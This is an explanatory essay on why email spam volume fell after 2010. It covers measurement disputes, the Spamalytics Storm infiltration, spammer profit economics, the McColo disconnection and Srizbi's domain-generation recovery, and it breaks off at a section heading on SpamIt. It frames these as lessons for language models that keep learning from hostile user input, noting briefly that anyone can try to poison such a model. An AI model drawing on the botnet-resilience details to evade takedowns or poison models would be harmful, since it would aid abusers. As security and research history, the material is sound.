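# What Reduced Email Spam, and What It Implies for Language Models That Keep Learning

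## How email spam makes money and how its volume is measured

Email spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or defraud the people who open it. An extra message costs its sender almost nothing, so a campaign can be profitable even when hardly anyone answers. Around 2009, spam made up roughly 85 to 90 percent of all email. Its volume peaked in the summer of 2010 and then, by most counts, dropped steeply. The security company Kaspersky (2026) put spam at 44.99 percent of the world's email traffic in 2025.

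People still disagree about why spam fell. One explanation is that it fell mostly because of action outside the mail filters, with accurate filtering playing a smaller part. Companies and police shut down the networks of machines that sent spam, mail providers adopted sender authentication (technical checks that the domain named as a message's sender authorised it), and card companies put pressure on the banks that took spammers' card payments.

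The dispute now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict and write text by training on large amounts of it. A learning language model keeps changing after release, as material from users or the web alters its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its stored memory. Anyone who can reach such a model can therefore try to teach it something false or harmful. Its developers can respond with robust learning, which means training methods and data checks meant to keep a model reliable when some of its input is hostile. They can also use ecosystem-level controls, which act on abusers' accounts, infrastructure, identity or income and leave the model unchanged.

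Mail providers had similar options. Their filters learned from incoming mail, which anyone could send, and spammers rewrote their messages to get past the filters. If measures outside the filters reduced spam while the filters only kept it from growing, developers of language models would have some reason to invest in measures outside the model. The reason would be limited because, unlike a spammer selling goods, someone who wants to corrupt a model may not need a shop or a bank.

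### One pharmacy email, from sender to bank

Around 2000, a single spammer might handle the mailing, the website, the card payments and the shipping. By 2010, specialists had divided up the work. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest description of the trade. It draws on nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam between August and October 2010 and on more than 100 test purchases.

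Much of the trade ran through affiliate programs, businesses that operated the shops, handled payments and paid spammers a commission on each sale, typically 30 to 50 percent. The programs supplied ready-made shop pages, sales statistics and sometimes web domains, and they made the contracts with payment firms and suppliers. The spammer only had to bring in customers. Police with the right jurisdiction had closed a few such programs, but Levchenko and colleagues judged the programs hard to attack directly.

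To reach customers, a spammer could rent a botnet, a network of infected computers that its operator controls remotely. Spammers had moved to botnets because mail operators had closed the open servers that once relayed anyone's mail, and had learned to refuse mail from known spam senders. A botnet spreads the sending over thousands of ordinary computers, each with its own network address. Its weak spot is its command servers, which send the infected computers their instructions. A takedown (cutting off, seizing or closing the infrastructure or organisation behind abuse) can stop a whole botnet from sending spam if it reaches those servers.

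On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet sent an email with a subject line advertising an official Viagra site. The body contained a picture of pills with their prices.

A receiving mail server has two chances to stop a message like this. When the infected computer connects, the server can look up its IP address on a blocklist, a shared list of addresses or domains from which mail servers refuse mail, and drop the connection before any text arrives. Blocklist compilers find many of these IP addresses with spamtraps, which are email addresses or domains that receive no legitimate mail and exist to collect spam. If the message gets through, a content filter uses its text and other features to classify it, and moves it to a separate folder if it looks like spam. Putting the sales pitch in a picture left the filter less text to analyze.

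A recipient who clicked on the picture went to a domain that the seller had registered nine days earlier with a Russian registrar. The machine that translated the domain name into a network address was in China, and the web server was in Brazil. The shop was called Pharmacy Express and belonged to Mailien, an affiliate program based in Russia. A registrar could suspend the domain, or a hosting company could disconnect the server. To guard against this, spammers advertised throwaway domains that redirected visitors to longer-lasting ones, and they paid extra for "bulletproof" hosting from companies that ignore complaints.

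The checkout sent the customer to a payment page on a server in Turkey. The money went to Azerigazbank in Baku, the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf. The pills arrived ten days later from a supplier in Chennai, India. A card network such as Visa can fine or expel an acquiring bank, and if the bank closes a seller's merchant account, the seller can no longer take card payments through it.

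Defenders could have acted against the botnet, the message, the domain, the server, the affiliate program or the bank account. The effect of each action depends on how quickly the seller finds a replacement. A chokepoint is a resource that abusers need, that few suppliers offer and that is slow or costly to replace. The case for outside measures depends largely on finding one.

### Four meanings of "spam fell"

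Spam volume is the number of spam messages sent or offered to mail servers, whether or not anyone sees them. Reports of a decline may refer to that number, to spam's share of all email, to the number of machines sending spam, or to inbox spam, which is the spam that reaches users' inboxes. These measures can change by very different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions.

Suppose a provider receives 900 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones a day, so spam makes up 90 percent of its mail. If spam halves to 450 messages and legitimate mail stays at 100, spam's share falls by only about eight points, to 82 percent. For the share to fall to 50 percent, spam would have to drop to 100 messages a day, a cut of almost nine tenths.

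Something very close to the invented case has happened. IT Business Edge's *June 2011 Spam and Phishing Report* (2011) gives figures from the American security company Symantec, which counted 121.5 billion spam messages a day in June 2010 and 39.2 billion a year later. Spam volume fell by about two thirds, but spam's share of all email fell only from 89.3 to 72.9 percent. The figures for both months imply about 14.6 billion legitimate messages a day, so legitimate mail stayed constant.

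Cisco, which makes network equipment and ran a mail-monitoring network called SenderBase, published figures that are harder to believe. *Spam Volumes In 2010* (Atkins, 2011) included SenderBase charts showing that spam fell steadily through the second half of 2010. A reader, Brett Watson, commented that spam's share of email had stayed between 85.1 and 85.8 percent throughout. Taken literally, this means that legitimate email fell about as fast as spam. Watson wondered whether the pattern came from how Cisco classified mail, which seems more likely.

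Counts of infected computers can also fall while spam volume rises. The security firm Commtouch, which later became Cyren, reported 142 billion spam and phishing messages a day in the last quarter of 2010 and 149 billion in the first quarter of 2011. Over the same period, the number of newly activated infected computers fell from 288,000 to 258,000 a day.

The amount of spam that reaches an inbox depends on both how much is sent and how much the filter stops. Cisco's *Spam Hits Three Year High-Water Mark* (2014) gives the example of a filter that stops 99.9 percent of spam, which lets through one message out of 1,000 and two out of 2,000. If the filter improved to 99.95 percent as the volume doubled, only one message would still get through, and the user would notice no change.

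### The record since 2008

Nobody counts all the world's email. Kaspersky uses spamtraps and mail provided by its clients and partners, and in 2010 it analysed about 1.5 million spam messages a day. It publishes yearly and quarterly reports, including *Spam evolution* for early 2010. The Messaging Anti-Abuse Working Group, an industry body first abbreviated as MAAWG and later as M3AAWG, collects figures that network operators volunteer. Its series of reports began before *Email Metrics Program* (2009) and continued after *Email Metrics Report #16*, and each report covers at least 100 million mailboxes. The operators count "abusive" email because the legal definition of spam varies between countries, and they include connections that their servers dropped. *How Reliable Is Symantec's Sub 50% Spam Level* (2015) compares several companies' figures for 2015.

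| Period | Share of email | Measured by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 89–92% (abusive) | Network operators | MAAWG |
| 2009 | 85.2% | Kaspersky | Kaspersky |
| June 2010 | 89.3% | Symantec | IT Business Edge |
| June 2011 | 72.9% | Symantec | IT Business Edge |
| 2011 | 80.26% | Kaspersky | Kaspersky |
| First half of 2014 | 90.1–90.2% (abusive) | Network operators | M3AAWG |
| First quarter of 2015 | 59.2% | Kaspersky | *How Reliable Is Symantec's Sub 50% Spam Level* |
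| June 2015 | 49.7% | Symantec | *How Reliable Is Symantec's Sub 50% Spam Level* |
| June 2015 | about 86% | Cisco | *How Reliable Is Symantec's Sub 50% Spam Level* |
| 2025 | 44.99% | Kaspersky | Kaspersky |

Kaspersky's series is the only one here that reaches the present. It implies that there were nearly six spam messages for every legitimate one in 2009 and about 0.8 in 2025, a sevenfold fall. If legitimate email grew over that period, the absolute volume of spam fell by a smaller factor.

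The operators' figures do not show the decline in spam that other measures show. According to MAAWG's *Email Metrics Report 14*, in the six quarters to mid-2010 operators delivered between 402 and 440 messages per mailbox each quarter and blocked seven to ten for each one delivered. By early 2014 they were delivering 831 to 987 and still blocking nine for each one delivered. By that count, the abusive mail aimed at an average mailbox had roughly doubled. But the figures are a poor measure of volume, because the group of operators reporting changes over time and operators cannot count the messages that would have followed a dropped connection.

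Absolute totals disagree even more. For June 2010, Symantec's figure was 121.5 billion spam messages a day, while Cisco's, as reported by Krebs on Security (2011), was 300 billion. A year later, Symantec's figure had fallen by 68 percent to 39.2 billion, and Cisco's by 87 percent to 40 billion. Symantec's own figures are also inconsistent, since another of its series, also reported by Krebs on Security, gives more than 225 billion a day for July 2010. For April 2011, Symantec counted 36.9 billion a day, whereas Commtouch (2011) had reported nearly 119 billion for the second half of March.

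Estimates of spam volume differ mainly because companies extrapolate from the mail they see. Cisco (2011) printed a chart of spam reported by SenderBase participants for the first half of that year, and its scale ends at 1.4 billion messages, so world totals of 40 billion must rest on a large multiplier. A former project leader of SenderBase acknowledged, in a comment under Cisco's 2014 post, that the company does not see all the world's mail and that its proportions are estimates. Companies also watch different mail. IIJ, a Japanese internet provider, has reported a spam share in the 40 percent range since the second quarter of 2011, while Symantec's figure for Japan in June 2011 was 69.2 percent. The companies seldom publish their methods, so outsiders cannot correct for either problem.

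Short-term changes within one series of spam measurements are more reliable than its level. When the large Rustock botnet went offline in March 2011, Symantec measured a fall of 33.6 percent in two days, according to Dark Reading, and Commtouch measured a fall of 30 percent, although their estimates of total spam differed widely. The date of the peak is less certain. Terry Zink's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (CircleID, 2012) puts it in May 2010. Symantec put it in July, and data from the Composite Blocking List's spamtraps, as Simpson reported, showed it in August. These differences matter because a takedown cannot have started a decline that was already under way.

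### Outside measures or filters

Commtouch (2012) credited "industry and government efforts" with cutting spam from about 150 billion messages a day before the Rustock takedown to 94 billion a day one year later. Many security writers took a similar view at the time. Krebs on Security (2013) matched several sharp falls in Symantec's series to takedowns and dated the lasting decline from the closure of SpamIt, a large affiliate program, in the autumn of 2010. It also warned that the graph showed correlation, not direct causation. Spammers may also have left email for social networks of their own accord.

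The rival explanation is that filters made spam unprofitable. A post at Communications of the ACM said email spam was apparently "a solved problem" and credited filters with cutting response rates by a factor of about 1,000 between 2003 and 2008, though this comparison relies on two separate studies. In *As the Internet evolves, is there a place for spam?* (McMillan, 2011), the convicted spammer Robert Soloway said he had made $20,000 a day in the late 1990s. By 2007, when he stopped, he was earning $20 a day. He said he would not enter the business now because the filters were too good.

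Soloway's story is good evidence that filters can ruin a spammer, but weaker evidence about their effect on spam volume, which peaked three years after he quit. One explanation from economists is that filters block everyone's spam, so a message that gets through reaches an emptier inbox and is more likely to make a sale. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* concludes from models of this kind that better filters raise the total amount of spam sent, even while inboxes stay tolerable. Other assumptions can reverse this result, because filters also lower the return on each message sent.

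Both explanations could therefore be right, because filters may have kept spam out of inboxes while takedowns or the loss of bank accounts reduced the amount that spammers sent. A lasting fall in spam volume that began soon after one of these actions, and appeared in more than one company's data, would be evidence that the action reduced sending.

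## What one 2008 pharmacy campaign earned from 350 million emails

A spammer stays in business as long as sales bring in more than it costs to send the mail. By 2008 outsiders could estimate the price of mailing and the commission on a sale, because the businesses involved advertised both. Nobody outside the trade knew how many messages it took to make one sale, and guesses about income were high. An IBM researcher claimed that a single botnet, Storm, was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day". *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how many messages a sale took by altering some of Storm's own mail.

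### Rewriting Storm's spam

Storm's operator issued instructions from a few master servers. Infected computers that outsiders could not reach directly became workers, which sent the spam. Those that outsiders could reach became proxies, which passed instructions from the master servers to the workers and carried the workers' reports back. Anyone could therefore run a proxy by infecting a reachable machine of their own. The researchers did this eight times, using virtual machines.

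A worker received a message template, a list of email addresses, and lists of words and web links to fill the template with. As these passed through the researchers' proxies, software replaced the links with ones to the researchers' own websites. It also added test mailboxes to each address list and later deleted them from the workers' delivery reports so the operator would not notice.

The researchers' pharmacy was a close copy of the shop Storm normally advertised. Visitors could browse it and fill a shopping cart, but anyone who clicked "Checkout" got an error page, so the site never collected a name, an address or a card number. The researchers counted each of these clicks as a purchase, though they could not tell whether the visitor would have completed the order or whether the card would have worked.

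Security companies and other researchers run programs that follow the links in spam, and these programs made 87 percent of the requests for the shop's pages. The team filtered them out by their behaviour, for example by excluding any visitor that followed links from several different messages. No such program reached the checkout, so errors in this filtering cannot have inflated the number of purchases.

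The team's ethical rule was that the experiment should leave no user worse off. Storm's workers switched to another proxy whenever one failed, so the same people would have received the same spam without the experiment, and those who clicked reached a harmless site instead of a criminal one. Two further campaigns used fake greeting cards to trick people into installing Storm, and there the team applied the rule by replacing the malware with a harmless program that reported back once and then quit. This defence addresses only harm, not the fact that the people who clicked had not agreed to take part in a study.

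### From 347 million addresses to 28 orders

The pharmacy campaign ran from 21 March to 15 April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses targeted | Rate from the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% | |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% | about 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.00303% | 1 in 7,860 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.0000081% | 1 in 376 |

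That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The largest loss came between the mail server and the shop, with only one in 7,860 accepted messages leading to a visit. The study could not separate the effect of filters from that of uninterested readers, because nobody knows how many of the 82.7 million accepted messages reached an inbox.

CCIED's project web page, *Spamalytics*, reports one infection for every 265,000 greeting-card emails in one campaign and one for every 178,000 in the other, so an infection was roughly 50 times as likely as a pharmacy order. Victims didn't have to pay anything, so no bank could have stopped those infections by refusing a payment.

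### What the filters and blocklists stopped

The test mailboxes give a rough idea of how much spam the filters stopped. About one in 15,000 pharmacy messages sent to the Gmail test mailboxes reached the inbox (0.00683 percent), compared with about one in 58,000 at Yahoo (0.00173 percent) and none at Hotmail. Hotmail refused most of Storm's mail at the server, while Gmail accepted much of it and then filed it as junk. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department, on a slightly lenient setting, let through about one in 760 (0.131 percent). Kanich and colleagues warned against ranking the services on one short campaign.

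These rates are too low to explain the visits. If every mailbox had been as well protected as Gmail's, only about 23,700 of the campaign's messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of those would have had to lead to a visit. Some people may have clicked on messages in their junk folders, but it is more likely that most of the visitors had mailboxes with weaker filters. The three big webmail services accounted for only about a sixth of the addresses, and the study found many smaller mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

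Response rates by country support the same conclusion. They were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States, and most countries with high response rates to the pharmacy spam also had high rates for the greeting cards. The researchers therefore attributed the differences to filtering quality and users' awareness of spam, rather than to a national taste for the product. If they were right, this spammer would have lost very little money in 2008 from better filters at Gmail, but a great deal from ordinary filters at the unprotected domains.

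Blocklists worked quickly but unevenly. For the first two weeks of the campaign, the researchers downloaded the Composite Blocking List every half hour. Of the 40,864 workers that sent delivery reports, 81 percent appeared on it at some point. About three quarters of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, typically more than four days before. The rest were typically added within an hour and a half afterwards. Most mail domains accepted a smaller share of a worker's messages once it was listed, though filters that had learned to recognise the campaign's text could have caused some of that drop. Other domains accepted as much as before, presumably because they did not use the list or one like it.

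### What the campaign earned

The 28 shopping carts totaled $2,731.88, a little over $100 for each day of the study. All but one were for male-enhancement products. The researchers' proxies handled about 1.5 percent of Storm's workers, so the whole botnet's pharmacy spam would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the active-day rate, a full year of sending would have produced about $3.5 million in sales. That is substantial revenue, but even $2 million a day would be about 200 times as much.

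The yearly figure is based on 28 purchases. If purchases arrive independently and at random, the data are compatible with anything from about $2.3 million to $5.1 million, allowing for chance alone. The figure also assumes that the researchers' share of the botnet was representative and that four weeks in spring were typical, an assumption Kanich and colleagues themselves called "dangerous". They also cautioned strongly against using their conversion rates in any other context.

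Two later studies measured the shops' income directly. One of them, *Show Me the Money* by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, used the fact that affiliate programs numbered their orders in sequence. Anyone could place two test orders a week apart and subtract the order numbers to find how many orders the program had received in between. In early 2011, seven pharmacy programs together received more than 82,000 orders a month, worth about $5.9 million based on cautious estimates of the average order. Mailien, the program behind the Viagra email that the Grum botnet sent in October 2010, accounted for about 7,900 of those orders and $460,000 of the revenue. These counts include orders that the bank later declined, so they are upper limits on completed sales.

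Then rival programs broke into each other's systems and leaked the sales records. *PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analysed the records of three programs, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, with combined sales of more than $185 million. GlavMed and SpamIt completed between 8 and 35 percent fewer sales than a count of order numbers would have suggested. But the average order was $115 at GlavMed and $135 at SpamIt, higher than the $100 found in 2008, so the two errors largely cancelled out. Estimates based on order numbers and a $100 sale came within 13 percent of actual revenue.

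The leaked accounts match the estimate for Storm less closely. If the spammer kept half of each sale, as the 2008 study assumed, $3.5 million in annual sales would have earned Storm's operator about $1.75 million a year. SpamIt's records, which cover almost three years, show only $169,000 in commissions to that operator for advertising its shops directly. The operator may have earned more from other programs or by renting out the botnet, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason to treat the larger one as a rough guess.

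*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. The revenue estimate draws on the infiltration studies, so it does not independently confirm them. Even if it is several times too low, spammers and their merchants took in only a small fraction of what spam cost everyone else.

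### A formula for the spammer's profit

The stages of the campaign combine into a simple formula:

**Profit = N × d × v × p × s × m − C**

- N is the number of messages sent.
- d is the share that mail servers accept.
- v is the number of visits per accepted message, which depends on both the content filter and the reader.
- p is the number of attempted purchases per visit.
- s is the share of purchases for which the payment succeeds.
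- m is the spammer's margin, meaning the money the spammer keeps from each paid order.
- C is the cost of the campaign.

The first four values come from the 2008 study. McCoy and colleagues found that 91 percent of sales at GlavMed and SpamIt ended in a successful payment, which gives s. Commissions were usually 30 to 40 percent, and 40 percent of the average $97.57 order gives a margin of about $39. With these values, the part of the campaign observed in the 2008 study would have earned the spammer about $994.

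The table changes one factor at a time and holds the others constant. Fractional orders are averages. The last column gives the highest price per million messages at which the mailing would have paid for itself.

| Case | Messages sent | Visits | Attempted purchases | Paid orders | Spammer's income | Break-even price per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 347.6 million | 10,522 | 28 | 25.5 | $994 | $2.86 |
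| Filters let through a tenth as much | 347.6 million | 1,052 | 2.8 | 2.5 | $99 | $0.29 |
| Half the bots vanish | 173.8 million | 5,261 | 14 | 12.7 | $497 | $2.86 |
| Nine in ten payments that used to succeed now fail | 347.6 million | 10,522 | 28 | 2.5 | $99 | $0.29 |

The formula multiplies its factors together, so a tenfold cut in any one of them costs the spammer nine tenths of the income, whether the cut comes from a filter, a takedown or a bank. Halving the botnet does less damage than the other two changes only because it is a smaller cut. The formula is therefore no reason to prefer measures outside the filter to the filter itself.

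The effect on profit depends on how the spammer pays for the mailing. In 2008 spam delivery cost a little under $80 per million messages, so a customer of a botnet would have paid over $25,000 to earn $994. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves. They noted that the pharmacy spam went to almost the same mix of mail domains as the greeting cards, which only the operators had reason to send. An owner's main cost is labour, which the researchers put at "two or three good programmers". The formula gives the owner about $1.3 million a year before costs if the whole botnet is used. Losing half the bots would leave about $640,000, probably still enough to carry on. A tenfold cut would leave about $130,000, which might not pay the programmers.

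Over seven months of 2010, the affiliate program RX-Promotion spent 71 percent of its revenue on commissions, pills, shipping, card processing and other costs tied to sales. It spent another 13 percent on overheads, and the owners kept the remaining 16 percent. If overheads stayed fixed and the other costs fell in proportion to sales, the program could have lost more than half its sales before it started losing money. McCoy and colleagues thought that even modest disruptions could hurt such businesses. This is more plausible for measures that raise costs, such as fines or higher processing fees, because an extra cost of 16 percent of revenue would have eliminated the profit.

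Stricter filters immediately reduce the spam that readers see, while failed payments don't reduce it until the spammer stops sending. But failed payments also prevent some sales that filters may miss. Returning customers brought in 38 percent of SpamIt's revenue, and a customer who goes straight back to the shop does not need to receive another email.

The table also assumes that the spammer does nothing in response. A spammer whose messages no longer get through can rewrite them or send ten times as many, and one who loses bots can infect more computers. Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm's greeting cards could recruit between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day. How long a cut lasts therefore matters as much as its size. A spammer who loses all income for one day loses 0.3 percent of a year's sales, while one who loses it for three months loses a quarter. RX-Promotion could keep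 replacing its web domains, on which it spent only 1.5 percent of its revenue. But when it lost card processing for its controlled drugs in May 2010, it needed 12 weeks to restore it.

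## The disconnection of the hosting company McColo in 2008

In November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company in California, and by most counts the world's spam volume fell by more than half within a day. Spammers needed about four months to restore that volume.

McColo rented out servers in an office tower in San Jose. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists, wrote in *Another one bytes the dust* that whoever controlled McColo was in Moscow. McColo's customers included the operators of some of the largest botnets. In *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?*, Krebs (2008) named Srizbi, Rustock, Mega-D and Cutwail as botnets that probably had command servers at McColo.

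John, Moshchuk and colleagues at the University of Washington had seen the same concentration by running captured bots in isolation and recording which servers they contacted (*Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*). Srizbi, Rustock, Mega-D and Pushdo, a relative of Cutwail, all used command servers in one block of network addresses. In the spring of 2008, Srizbi alone sent 35 percent of the spam that reached the university.

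### How two providers cut McColo off

Security researchers had complained to McColo for two years. Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro said in Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* (2008) that when McColo responded at all, it might just give a domain a new network address. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) reported that Brian Krebs, then a reporter at The Washington Post, gathered evidence from security companies for four months. On Monday 10 November he sent it to the companies that provided more than 90 percent of McColo's connection to the rest of the internet, according to an extract from his report posted on the NANOG mailing list for network operators.

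Two of the providers, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, disconnected McColo the next day, at about 4:30 p.m. Eastern time. They did so by choice, since no prosecutor had charged McColo with a crime. Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric told Krebs the company already checked blocklists for customers who sent spam. That check could not find McColo's command servers, because the spam came from infected computers elsewhere. John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, suspected that the providers had known something.

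After the disconnection, the computers were still infected but no longer received instructions. The Srizbi, Rustock and Pushdo bots had the network address of their command server written into the program, and when that server stopped responding, they sent nothing. Mail operators could not have stopped the spam by refusing mail from McColo's addresses, because hardly any of it came from there, as Lewis (2008) explained to other network engineers in *McColo*.

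On Saturday 15 November, McColo got back online through a reseller for the European provider Telia. Spamhaus wrote that the connection lasted no more than a few hours, while Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control* quoted a report of about 12 hours, during which McColo sent up to 15 megabytes a second to servers in Russia. Telia then cancelled the connection. The security company FireEye estimated that Rustock's operators used the time to regain 10,000 to 15,000 of their roughly 100,000 bots.

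### Why estimates of the drop ranged from 5 to 90 percent

Spamhaus saw spam fall by about 60 percent but noted that other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Most large observers reported figures close to its own. Krebs's *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (2008) gives a figure of 66 percent, measured by the email security company IronPort. Symantec and its subsidiary MessageLabs reported 65 percent in Scoop's *Spam Levels Rise Again, Post-McColo* (2008), and Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, gave 70 percent.

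Spamhaus thought the low figures came from observers who counted spam only after a blocklist had refused most of it. Suppose a mail server receives 1,000 spam messages a day, 700 of them from botnets controlled through McColo. Its blocklist stops 90 percent of those 700 and half of the other 300, so 220 messages get past it. If the 700 disappear, 150 get past it. An observer who counts every message sees spam fall by 70 percent, while one who counts only what gets past the blocklist sees it fall by 32 percent.

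The share of spam that came from Srizbi also varied by location. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) identified Srizbi's messages by unusual settings in the data packets that opened each connection. In the months measured before the disconnection, Srizbi sent 11 to 15 percent of the spam arriving at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and 30 to 45 percent at a company in Tokyo, so stopping Srizbi would have removed a much larger share of the spam at the Tokyo company.

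### Which spam disappeared at a British provider

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, from 6 October to 24 November 2008. Total spam fell sharply after the disconnection and varied much less from day to day. Legitimate mail stayed at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so a loss of customers cannot explain the change.

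This provider ran incoming mail through several lightweight checks, which varied by customer, before its content filter. For example, it could refuse mail from addresses on a Spamhaus blocklist, or temporarily reject mail from an unfamiliar sender to see whether the sender would try again.

Two of the checks that take little computation became much less useful after the disconnection. For a few customers, the provider rejected mail to addresses that did not exist. This had removed as many as 900,000 messages on some days, but afterward it removed only about 50,000 a day. The number of messages the provider refused because of a blocklist also fell by a larger percentage than total spam. The blocklist evidence is weaker because it covers few customers and only the first half of November.

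Evidently, the botnets at McColo had sent a great deal of mail to addresses that did not exist, and much of the rest had come from computers already on blocklists. Most of this spam would never have reached a reader, so its disappearance saved mail servers a lot of work but made little difference to inboxes.

The provider's overall figures show a weaker effect. Before the disconnection, the early checks stopped between 32 and 56 percent of each day's spam, and afterwards they stopped about 43 percent. Compared with a day at the top of the old range, the share left for the content filter rose from 44 to 57 percent. But 43 percent is near the middle of that range, so the split between the early checks and the content filter may hardly have changed on an average day. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) summarised the study as finding a much smaller reduction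 at the content filter than at the earlier stages. That summary best fits a comparison with the heaviest days. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, on Light Blue Touchpaper, explained that much of the day-to-day variation was in spam that never needed the content filter.

Clayton's results still give good reason to think that a takedown can remove mostly the spam that was easiest to block, so users may notice a smaller drop than the headline figure. He did not measure inbox spam, however. Adam O'Donnell of Cloudmark, which made the provider's content filter, told Krebs that people with very good filters "probably didn't benefit", while those with weaker ones probably saw a significant drop. One contributor to NANOG's *McColo and SPAM* even had the impression that his own accounts received more spam after the shutdown, and suggested that it was coming from new sources not yet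 on blocklists.

The disconnection may have hurt spammers more than it helped most users, because most of the missing spam would have gone to weakly filtered mailboxes. Mailboxes like these probably supplied most of the visitors to Storm's pharmacy.

### Four months to recover

Spam began to rise again within two weeks, but observers disagreed about how fast. Dark Reading's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown* gives a December figure from the security company Marshal8e6. Stern's *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (2009) used IronPort's data and found that spam had fully recovered by early February. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dated the full recovery several weeks later.

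| Date | Where measured | Spam volume compared with before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2008 | Symantec and MessageLabs | about 67% | Scoop |
| December 2008 | Marshal8e6 | about 40% of September's level | Dark Reading |
| Late January 2009 | Google's business customers | about 77% | Google |
| Early February 2009 | IronPort | 100% | Stern |
| February 2009 | University of Washington | about 80% | John and colleagues |
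| Second half of March 2009 | Google's business customers | 100% | Google |
| April 2009 | A site on the research network GEMnet2 | almost 100% | Mori and colleagues |
| April 2009 | Company in Tokyo | about half of the peak | Mori and colleagues |

The January figure combines two of Google's numbers, a fall of 70 percent, then a rise of 156 percent from the low point. Google's volume had been roughly constant before the disconnection, so the old level is a reasonable baseline.

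If spam volume rose evenly from 30 to 100 percent of its old level over 18 weeks, the disconnection prevented roughly six weeks' worth of spam at the old rate. If sales had fallen in proportion to volume, spammers as a group would have lost about 12 percent of a year's income.

### How Srizbi regained control of its bots

Srizbi sent the mail for a commercial service called Reactor Mailer. According to Stern, customers set up campaigns, and a server distributed the work to infected computers, much as Storm's master servers did. IronPort estimated that at its peak the service sent as many as 80 billion messages a day, or 60 percent of the world's spam. The service rented at least 25 servers from McColo, and all its command servers were in the same building and block of network addresses.

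Srizbi's programmers had prepared for the loss of these servers. A bot that could not reach its usual server calculated a list of random-looking domain names and tried them one after another until one connected it to a working server. The operators could calculate the same list, register one of the names and point it at a new server.

FireEye also worked out the calculation and registered the names first. Keizer (2008) reported in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* that the list changed every three days, and that after buying a couple of hundred domains the company decided it could not afford to continue. The operators registered the next five names. Late on 25 November, bots began connecting to new servers in Estonia, which gave them an updated version of Srizbi with the Estonian addresses built in.

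The Estonian servers stayed online for only about 13 hours, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008). About 100,000 infected computers could have connected in that time, though nobody knew how many did. The operators sent templates for Russian spam, probably as a test, but lost the servers before they could start an English campaign. One server in Frankfurt was still running.

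Accounts conflict on whether Srizbi recovered. Stewart (2009), who directed malware research at the security company SecureWorks, wrote in mid-January 2009 that it still had not. Stern wrote that by early February it was again sending 60 percent of all spam. That month Microsoft added Srizbi to its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which cleans infected Windows computers, and nearly all the remaining infections disappeared within weeks. But a year after the disconnection, an executive at M86 Security said in eWeek (2009) that Srizbi had never recovered from it.

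The counts by Mori and colleagues suggest that Srizbi stayed small. At the company in Tokyo, Srizbi's share of spam was only 6 percent in January and 8 percent in February. The older version of the malware, which had been much more widespread, never came back. Stern also reported that Microsoft's cleanup returned worldwide spam volume to its mid-2007 level, which is hard to reconcile with Google's finding of a full recovery in March.

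### Why spam recovered without Srizbi

Spammers didn't need Srizbi, because they could rent another botnet. Stewart pointed out that the easy-to-use rental systems made it simple to change supplier. Cutwail, which the disconnection had barely affected, soon sent more spam than before. Xarvester, a minor botnet at the start of 2008, became one of the largest senders. Stewart said in Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* that Mega-D had returned to its original strength. Rustock recovered more slowly and kept sending spam until its seizure in 2011.

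Hosting was therefore a weak chokepoint, because the many botnet operators who had chosen McColo could find another host. According to Spamhaus, many of McColo's command servers had come from Intercage, another American host that had gone offline a few weeks earlier.

The disconnection may still have made spamming more expensive, as Ferguson had hoped. Google suggested in March 2009 that spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent less mail, or were running them below capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. It inferred this from the pattern of spam volume, without direct evidence of spammers' plans.

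Later disconnections had even shorter effects. In 2009, spam recovered less than a month after the hosting company 3FN was disconnected, and two days after another, Real Host, was disconnected, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Spam fighters then shifted their focus from hosting companies to the botnets themselves.

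## The closure of SpamIt and the seizure of the Rustock botnet, 2010–2011

Spam fell again in the autumn of 2010, this time partly because one of the biggest buyers of spam had closed. SpamIt, then the largest pharmacy affiliate program, stopped accepting customers from spammers on 1 October. The operators of Rustock, the largest spam botnet, had earned most of their known commissions from SpamIt. Rustock stopped sending spam at Christmas, started again in January for a different program, and stopped for good on 16 March 2011, when Microsoft and US marshals seized its command servers. A year later, spam volume was still well below its level before the seizure.

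### Why SpamIt closed

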